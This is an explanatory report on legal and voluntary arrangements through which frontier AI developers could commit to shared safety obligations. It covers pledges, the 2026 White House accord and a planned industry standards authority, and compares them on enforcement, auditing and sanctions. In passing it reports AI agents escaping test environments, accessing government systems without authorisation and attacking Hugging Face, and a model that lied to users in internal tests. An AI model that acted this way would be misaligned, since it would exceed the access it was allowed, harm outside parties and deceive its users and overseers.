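# Common legal bodies through which AI developers could bind themselves to safety obligations

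## What a shared safety body is and what it would have to do

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In late 2026 they include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies compete hard for customers, staff and investors, and several of their leaders now say they want common safety rules. They can easily promise to be careful, but it is much harder to bind one another to promises that no company can quietly drop when keeping them becomes expensive.

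The term "shared safety body" covers any organisation or agreement through which two or more developers accept the same safety obligations. Examples range from a contract between two developers to a membership organisation with its own inspectors and the power to fine.

### Why rivals might want common rules

Suppose a developer has finished a model but has doubts about it that two more months of testing would settle. If it waits, a rival that skips such tests can release its own model first and take the customers, and the public gets an untested model anyway. The rival can reason the same way, so both may test less than they would like, even if each would gladly wait if the other did too. A common rule that requires both to wait lets each finish testing without losing its place in the market to the other, though the delay still costs money.

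People who run these companies describe their situation in much this way. Amodei (2026), writing as chief executive of Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In July 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, Hassabis described an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He has since become the company's chair. Both men have an interest in the matter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, fully accepts the point about the race to the bottom, but adds that Anthropic is currently winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

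Some people in the industry doubt that common rules are needed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly digest from the London law firm Fladgate. OpenAI gave this argument some support in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had proved adept at lying to users in internal tests, though no outside body forced it to. But Fladgate calls that decision a rare instance, and a company's own incentives are weakest where the harm would fall on strangers or be hard to trace to the model that caused it.

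A more hopeful alternative to common rules is leadership by example, which Amodei (2026) calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic asks people who accept a job there because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, even though being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that a company that races to set an example induces others to race too, and that Anthropic's example is still woefully inadequate. Even on Amodei's account, the method depends on recruits, customers or journalists noticing a practice and caring about it, and it cannot compel a company that declines to adopt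 the practice.

Common rules do have such a hold, at least in principle, but they raise their own legal difficulty, because agreements between rivals are suspect under competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the laboratories that working together on safety could attract antitrust regulators' attention. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raises the possibility that antitrust law would prevent a coordinated pause in development.

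The question became pressing in 2026 because AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, began to access external systems without authorisation. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed that agents had escaped from test environments, according to Fladgate. In June, an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's portal for Medicare statistics, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meanwhile, the heads of the laboratories were moving closer to agreement. By July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI had published proposals for outside testing of frontier models before release. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI publicly backed him.

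### From a company's own policy to a public regulator

The possible arrangements can be ordered by how hard it is to escape an obligation. This is separate from how strict the obligation is, since a company can set itself much stricter rules than a government would impose.

A single company's own policy is at the weak end of the range because the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, requires the company to add safeguards as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

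Developers who pledge jointly make their promise to one another as well as to the public, so breaking it is embarrassing. In the "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026, ten AI companies and six governments pledged, among other things, to allow some independent testing of models and to shut systems down when things go wrong. It is not yet clear how anyone will enforce these commitments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

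A company that breaches a contract can be taken to court. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a contract that would be about the smallest possible shared safety body. According to Fladgate, the agreement would be legally binding, and each company would test the other's commercial models for weaknesses and guarantee not to keep the other's data.

A self-regulatory organisation is a private membership body with power to make rules for its members and to discipline them. The nearest thing to an example in AI is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is unclear whether it would meet the definition. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety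 Body By Early 2027* (2026) lists two jobs for it, neither of which includes a power to discipline members: setting practical benchmarks for the safety commitments that the three companies have already made in public, and helping developers test models before release.

Under co-regulation, a private body writes or applies the rules, and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them. Hassabis proposed such an arrangement in July 2026, with an industry-funded standards body under US federal oversight. The body would begin with voluntary reviews of new models, and passing a review could later become a requirement for offering any frontier model in the United States.

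Direct public regulation, in which the state both makes and enforces the rules, is at the strong end. Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate safety duties for frontier AI companies and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) outlines the plan, for which there was no draft law yet.

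The most important distinction in this range is between self-regulation and co-regulation. In self-regulation, an industry writes, checks and enforces its own rules, with no public authority over the process. Pledges, contracts and unsupervised membership bodies are all self-regulation in this sense (a court may enforce a contract between two developers, but it doesn't set the terms). The term "self-regulatory organisation" can be confusing, because in some industries a public regulator supervises the organisation. The usual model in the AI debate is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hassabis cites FINRA as a model and keeps the federal oversight. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits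 Times, 2026) describes the three companies' project as also modelled on FINRA, but if The Information's account is right, they plan to go ahead without government supervision. A FINRA without the SEC above it would be a rather different institution, so it matters whether people who cite FINRA as a model mean to include the government supervision.

Certification can appear almost anywhere in the range. It is a formal statement, by a body other than the developer, that a model or company meets a stated standard. Its force depends on what a company cannot do without the certificate. Altman's version, as Axios summarise it, is an international forum led by the United States that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Such a certificate would be worth much more to its holder than one that only entitles a company to put a badge on its website,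 even if the tests behind the two were identical.

The three chief executives disagreed about how binding oversight should be when Axios compared their positions in July. Amodei favoured a federal agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, with the power to block releases from its first day. Hassabis preferred to start with voluntary reviews and make them compulsory once the tests had been shown to work. The argument for starting with voluntary reviews is that nobody yet has a reliable test protocol, and a state that requires an unreliable one imposes a burden without improving safety. The argument against is that the voluntary phase may not end.

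### Five questions for any such body

To hold a firm to account, someone has to be able to establish that it broke an obligation, and the firm has to face unwelcome consequences. Whether an arrangement can do this depends on whom it binds, what it obliges them to do, who checks that they comply, what happens after a breach, and how easily a firm can leave.

A shared safety body's rules have to specify which companies and which models they cover. If a rival stays outside, a member that delays a release can again lose customers to it, which is the problem common rules are supposed to solve. Google and Meta were missing from the Paris call when BetaKit reported on it, as were the American and Chinese governments, and Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards altogether. The rules also need a definition of a frontier model. Hassabis would set a threshold based on scores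 on a regularly updated set of benchmark tests, and would apply the rules to any model above it, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer publishes it openly. Exempting models below the threshold would spare most startups, but a small company whose model crosses it would face a certification process for which, as Axios points out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts.

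A shared safety body's rules can be too vague to break. The Dumfries House Principles, which leading AI companies helped to draft after a meeting with King Charles III and which appeared on 4 December 2026, state that "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had violated this principle. However, the principles are expressly not an attempt to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Hassabis's proposal that developers hand over their models for review "up to 30 days before release" is much easier to check, but "up to" sets no clear minimum, so a company that handed over its model the evening before release would arguably comply.

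Rules can also apply at the wrong stage. The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating covers models already on sale, and Hassabis's reviews would begin shortly before release. But many of the escapes of 2026 happened while developers were still testing their agents, and a check at the point of sale comes too late for those. Amodei's proposal applies earlier, to the training process.

The company's own staff, a rival, a public agency, or an auditor could do the checking. An auditor is an outside party that examines whether a developer has met its obligations. Musk has suggested that laboratories test one another's models. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. He reports that Anthropic had begun working with some by November. Whoever does the checking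 needs questions that the company has not seen, because a developer that knows the test can train its model to pass it. Hassabis would therefore have the standards body begin with tests written in consultation with the laboratories and later write its own in secret. He would also have the industry pay for most of the work. This is practical, because good testers and large amounts of computing power are expensive, but it carries a continuing risk. A rule-making body that depends on the firms it oversees for money and expertise can come to serve them instead of the public, which is known as capture.

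A sanction is a penalty imposed on a member for breaking a rule, such as a fine, publication of the breach, suspension or expulsion. The plans of 2026 are least detailed on sanctions. Australia's government promises "significant penalties" but has not yet named a figure. The federal agency that Amodei favours could stop a release, and so could Hassabis's body once its tests became compulsory. For a company in a close race, a blocked release is probably a heavier sanction than most fines, because it takes away the lead that the company broke the rule to gain.

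A voluntary body can discipline its members only up to the value they place on membership, because a member that can resign freely will leave rather than accept a punishment that hurts more than resigning. Under Australia's plan, a developer could leave only by giving up the Australian market. Voluntary arrangements have no comparable barrier. For two years, most major laboratories had given government safety institutes access to their models for testing, before or shortly after release. Then, in September 2026, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before release, which Fladgate describe as a first for a major model. Anthropic had broken no rule, but critics objected, and the British government came under more pressure to put its institute on a statutory footing.

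## What developers have promised so far and how far they kept it

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, agreed to voluntary safety commitments at the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

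The companies' promises included having both their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous weaknesses (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, and developing ways to detect AI-generated content. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited any commitment that mentioned particular models to generative models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Those commitments therefore did not cover a new model that merely equalled GPT-4. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

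Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but the journalists O'Brien and Miller noted when the White House announced them that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. This began to matter after the November 2024 presidential election, when reporters for FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked the sixteen signatories whether they would keep to the commitments under Donald Trump. Only some explicitly said that they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which did not break the commitments, since signatories did not have to say whether they still held to them.

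### What outsiders could find out

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023 to score all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

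The eleven companies that scored zero may not all have broken their promises. A company with excellent security may publish nothing about it, because describing its defences would help a thief. Several signatories, such as Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, are not frontier developers and may never have trained a model powerful enough for the commitments to cover.

Public disclosure can also make a company look safer than it is, since a good written policy earns marks whether or not the staff follow it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing of models. Nobody could have learned this from a published safety policy. Companies also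 miss some failures themselves. According to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the SEC in mid-2026, and the company did not notice at the time.

Disclosure is much better evidence of compliance when the company promised to disclose, because staying silent then breaks the promise. The companies were weak on these promises too. A year after the commitments, MIT Technology Review found some progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity and marking AI-generated content, as FedScoop reports. It found more left to do on publicly reporting what systems can do and on channels for outsiders to report problems. Where a company did act, it's hard to know whether the pledge was the cause. Most developers would have red-teamed their models anyway, if only to avoid embarrassment.

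### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

Shortly after the first signing in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation that promotes discussion and joint work on AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum gives the rivals a permanent place to compare safety practices and exchange information about threats, which a pledge alone does not. Judged by the five questions, though, it falls well short of a self-regulatory organisation. It has no inspectors and no scale of penalties, and a member can resign without losing access to any market.

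Of the pledges so far, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments came closest to a real restraint. Sixteen companies from several continents signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Each company promised to publish how it would measure the risks of its frontier models, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not sufficiently mitigate the risks.

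This promise is much more demanding than a promise to carry out tests, because it specifies what the company must do when the tests go badly. But each company decides what level of risk is intolerable, so it can comply by setting that level high or by describing it so vaguely that no test result would clearly exceed it.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares three early safety policies published by AI companies. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's safeguards were inadequate. They were more tentative about accountability, saying only that the companies intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. The companies also kept the right to update the policies as their understanding of the risks improved. Some such right is reasonable in a field that changes this quickly,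 but it also lets a company loosen its rules.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) later scored twelve companies' published policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They suggest that a company could keep its Seoul commitments with a policy that risk managers in other industries would consider thin. They don't show that any company broke those commitments, because the companies had never agreed to meet these criteria. The scores also cover only written policies, and a company might ignore even a strong one.

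### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had long been the best-known promise to pause development. In earlier versions, the company committed to pausing if it lacked adequate safeguards for the models it was building. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports.

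Anthropic cited competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe than if the careful one had continued. This is a serious argument, and anyone who thinks rivals need common rules already accepts most of it. But a pledge to pause only matters when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic's exception for close races removes the pledge when outsiders would most want to rely on it.

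The episode also shows how little the joint promises added to the company's own. The Seoul pledge made no exception for a company in a close race, so Anthropic's new policy is arguably inconsistent with it, though one could also argue that the pledge still lets Anthropic decide for itself which risks are intolerable. No one has the authority to settle the question, and no other signatory could have held Anthropic to its old policy.

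### The White House accord of September 2026

By the summer of 2026, escapes by AI agents had given the US government a reason to seek new promises from developers. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others agreed to its first attempt, a voluntary framework under which the government could review frontier models. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Without seeing the terms, the public cannot tell whether a company has complied with them.

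The next agreement was public. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The text is only 308 words long by the count of AI Central, a newsletter critical of the accord. It describes four "layers of controls and audits" for any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

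1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
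4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer requires monitoring during training as well as deployment, so it starts earlier than the pre-release reviews Hassabis proposed. The duty to prevent unintended access presumably also covers a company's internal tests, from which many of the agents escaped.

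The companies commit themselves more firmly in some sentences than in others. The list of layers follows the words "we believe each company should implement". A former official criticizes this wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official's team used to negotiate binding agreements for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Government lawyers there would immediately strike out "believe" and "should", the official writes, because nobody can show that a company has violated a belief. By the official's reading, the companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

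However, the accord ends more firmly than that criticism suggests. The signatories declare that the controls and audits are critical whether or not the law requires them, and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company that never appointed an auditor would struggle to claim it had promised nothing. The vagueness of the promised measures is a bigger problem than the verb. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank broadly in favour of the accord, asks who would determine whether a company's controls are "robust". For now each company can decide for itself, and Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, likewise objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

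The auditor is the most promising part of the accord because it brings in someone from outside the company. But the government does not appoint a common auditor, and there is no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can choose an auditor it likes. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the same company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. Görgen adds that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a sanction. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the accord would ensure that the board knew, but customers, rivals and the government might never find out.

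Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories agreed no penalties, so a company that ignored the accord would mainly risk the president's displeasure, apart from a possible Federal Trade Commission case over a broken public promise. That displeasure may still matter. The Cato Institute asks whether the government might punish a company through other powers, such as the export controls it has used against Anthropic's models. Cato regards this as a defect, because an executive that can choose its own grounds and penalties can also use them against a company it dislikes for other reasons. The threat of such punishment might well frighten companies without making them safer.

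It is also unclear how much the accord requires beyond what the companies were already doing. AI Central claims that every signatory already operated all four layers. KIOS said more cautiously that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had previously promised to. If so, the accord will make the most difference at the signatory with the weakest controls and may change little at the others.

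### The deadlines of December 2026 and January 2027

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories (SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it now owns), and the White House announced deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to the broadcaster CNA. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

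These dates make the accord easier to check than any earlier pledge. In January 2027, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have missed a deadline the White House announced.

Less will be in place by then than the dates might suggest. The companies agreed only to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls by the end of December, according to the fuller quotation in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. The board committees may meet to review compliance on the day those standards are due, so they may have little to review. Since the standards are "internal", each company may also write its own, and passing an audit at one company might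 then mean something quite different from passing at another.

### The Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles

The two pledges that followed the accord have different signatories and weaker means of checking compliance. The signatories of the Paris call of November 2026 include the developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada, and the governments of Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. BetaKit reports that, besides the independent testing and emergency shutdowns already described, they agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models and to develop and follow common technical standards. The promise of common standards goes further than the accord's promise to meet about them. But Google and Meta, two of the companies whose agents had escaped in 2026, did not sign the call.

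The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December attracted some of the missing companies. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended their launch at Buckingham Palace, according to The National. Hassabis, the most prominent technologist behind the principles, said there that they begin to address questions which "cannot be left to technologists alone". The principles are mainly a statement of ethics, that AI should serve human dignity and benefit societies, so it would be unfair to criticise them for lacking auditors or fines. But they are not evidence that developers have bound themselves to anything.

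### Whether voluntary promises are worth having

The best argument for voluntary promises is speed. Congress was at an impasse over AI in September 2026, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and proposals in an earlier House task force report, according to Duball. The White House and the companies could agree on a page of text without waiting for a majority. They could presumably revise it just as quickly, while a law that names the wrong test may stay in force for years.

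The Cato Institute values this flexibility and thinks the accord could become a basis for later regulation. If courts came to treat its controls and audits as standard practice, they could judge by those standards whether a company that caused harm had been reckless, even if the company had never signed. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. Supporters of voluntary commitments made the same argument in 2023. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety hoped the commitments would lead to binding rules.

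Events since then have only partly supported that hope. Biden did build on the commitments in an executive order of October 2023, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The published safety policies that companies promised in Seoul have lasted better, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers now includes something similar. A voluntary promise can therefore become law, but only if a government wants the law, and the promise does little to make a government want it. It might even delay legislation if politicians can cite it as a reason to wait. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" after the meeting in September, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*.

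The newsletter AI Central argues that if Congress copies the accord into law, the six signatories will have written their own rules around structures they already have, while smaller rivals will have to pay to build them. Even the Cato Institute accepts that smaller companies had no say in the accord, and it asks what would happen if a new frontier developer emerged and declined to follow it. The capture argument is plausible, but it could be used against any rule that requires an outside audit, since audits cost small companies proportionately more than large ones. Without such a rule, nobody may audit the large companies either. AI Central's more specific complaint is harder to answer. Several of the signatories had spent September calling for binding oversight, and the accord they then signed asks for less than any of them had demanded in public.

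The table compares the six arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who is covered | What members promise | Who checks | After a breach | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies, most of them American; mainly models beyond the frontier of 2023 | Red-teaming, security, sharing and publishing information | No named auditor; academics scored public disclosures | No agreed penalty | No procedure; meant to last until regulation replaced them |
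| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Member companies | Joint work on safety and exchange of information | No inspectors | No scale of penalties | Resignation |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, including one from China | A published risk policy; no development or deployment if risks stay intolerable | Each company, by its own thresholds; outsiders can read the policies | No agreed penalty | No procedure; companies can rewrite their own policies |
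| White House accord, September 2026 | Six US companies | Internal controls, an internal team, an external audit and a board committee | An auditor of the company's choice, reporting to its board | No agreed penalty; possible government displeasure | No known procedure |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Ten companies and six governments; not Google or Meta | Some independent testing, disclosure, common standards and emergency shutdowns | Some independent testers | Enforcement unclear | No known procedure |
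| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Companies that choose to support them | Broad ethical principles | Nobody | None intended | Nothing to leave |

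## The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI grew out of the federally supervised standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed on 14 July 2026. The plan that unnamed sources described in September does not include federal supervision. A private body can bind its own members by contract, but it cannot keep a dangerous model off the market if the model's developer never joined.

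### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis suggested that the United States set up a standards body to write the tests for frontier models. Federal agencies and the government's National Labs would help run the tests that involve national security. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and check whether an agent tries to get around its safety restrictions or shows signs of deception. They would also check for good practices, such as watermarks on AI-generated images and human-readable reasoning steps.

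A company would become a "Frontier Lab", without applying for membership, once one of its models scored above the body's thresholds. Hassabis expects the title to carry prestige. The body would encourage these companies to publish technical details of their models, maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and pay for safety research. Hassabis mentions making only the model tests compulsory later, so a company with careless internal security might still be able to sell its models if they passed.

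The voluntary reviews would start "up to 30 days before release". Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, paraphrases this as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule.

In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026. He warned that within 18 months open-source models, which no government could control, might have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. Review before release matters most for such models, because a developer cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

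Kahn thinks that compulsory tests could become the global standard in practice, much as many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. But he points out that the tests would not apply to a model that a government built for its own military, since that government would not care about access to the American market.

Hassabis only briefly mentions the body's greatest power, which would be to coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier laboratories if the situation became serious enough. Competition law may be an obstacle. He does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or how the body would verify that the companies had slowed down. To do so, it would need people who can see training as it happens, such as the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed in September.

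### The federal designs of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan in June that gave the central role to a government agency. The plans differ, for example, in what would happen if testers found, shortly before a release, that a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, do the testing. The tests would be mandatory, but CAISI could only recommend safeguards. The company would have to publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model anyway. It could also release the model if CAISI missed a legal deadline, even if CAISI lacked the staff or computers to meet it. The deadline would protect developers from bureaucratic delays, but it would also let Congress disable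 the system by underfunding CAISI.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with his essay is more tentative and offers lawmakers a set of options. An agency could fine the company, forbid it to deploy further frontier models until it had corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent arbitrary decisions, lawmakers could make the agency go to court first. They could also require one of several listed grounds, such as an independent evaluator's finding that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, rather than let the agency act on its own assessment of the risk. Anthropic also accepts that policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model". Axios' description of an agency that could block releases from its first day therefore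 fits Amodei's essay better than Anthropic's framework.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan as uneven. The plan is precise about preemption, under which federal law would override state laws on the same risks, but much vaguer about how to measure the risks, where to set the thresholds and who would do the assessing. Hassabis is open to a similar complaint, since he leaves the tests and thresholds to the future body. This seems more forgivable, because a body with its own technical staff could probably write them faster than Congress.

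### How the federal plan became a private one

By July, developers had a practical reason to want a permanent body with known rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* describes how quickly the government changed course in June. On 2 June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after negotiations that, Axios reports, had no established procedure. Developers probably preferred the prospect of a month's review by technical experts.

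Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, endorsed Hassabis's proposal, and Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, usually opposes technology regulation but thought the proposal better than direct government regulation. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for a similar body and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The SEC would have supervised the body. It is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, although its usual role is regulating stock markets.

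The plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of The Information's reporting for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

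If this account is right, the lack of federal oversight may be a stage that the White House insisted on, not what the companies wanted. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were still calling for tighter safety rules on 30 November. OpenAI had written in June that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules", which is hard to reconcile with a private authority unless the authority is temporary.

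The companies have confirmed very little. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, The Straits Times reported. Nearly everything else comes from unnamed people. They told The Information, for *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, that the three companies had been talking before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Unnamed people were also the source for The Information's 24 September report, which gave the authority's tentative name and launch date and said it would have no government oversight. Stan notes that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified that report. She and 李 both rely on it, so their articles do not confirm it independently.

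As of early December 2026, there is no reliable confirmation that the authority has launched, although a news aggregator claimed that it did so in October. The sources had spoken of a launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, so the lack of confirmation does not mean that the companies have abandoned the plan.

### What the authority would do

According to 李, the authority would support tests before release, spell out the companies' existing promises, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors.

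Certifying auditors might be the most useful of these. The White House accord lets a company choose any external auditor, and a common list of qualified auditors would at least rule out the weakest. But the signatories are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, so they will probably have chosen before the authority has certified anyone. A company could also pick the most lenient auditor on the list. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators, so that highly rated ones could be assigned at random in the most serious cases. A private authority could similarly assign its certified auditors at random.

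The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it has the resources to keep up. CAISI has not been very stable either, and Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months in the post. A second set of tests might catch dangers that the first missed, but it would also let a company advertise whichever result it preferred, unless both testers published their findings.

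Nobody has publicly said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. If it can do nothing, its standards will be recommendations, though they may still influence auditors, insurers and courts because three large companies back them.

### Who would control it

The authority's vulnerability to capture will depend largely on its constitution. The September reports include almost no details of that constitution beyond the people being considered for the top posts.

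Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority. It would include winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, along with other experts and representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. An independent majority is a poor defence against capture if the companies choose the independent directors, because a director who hopes for another term has a reason not to upset them.

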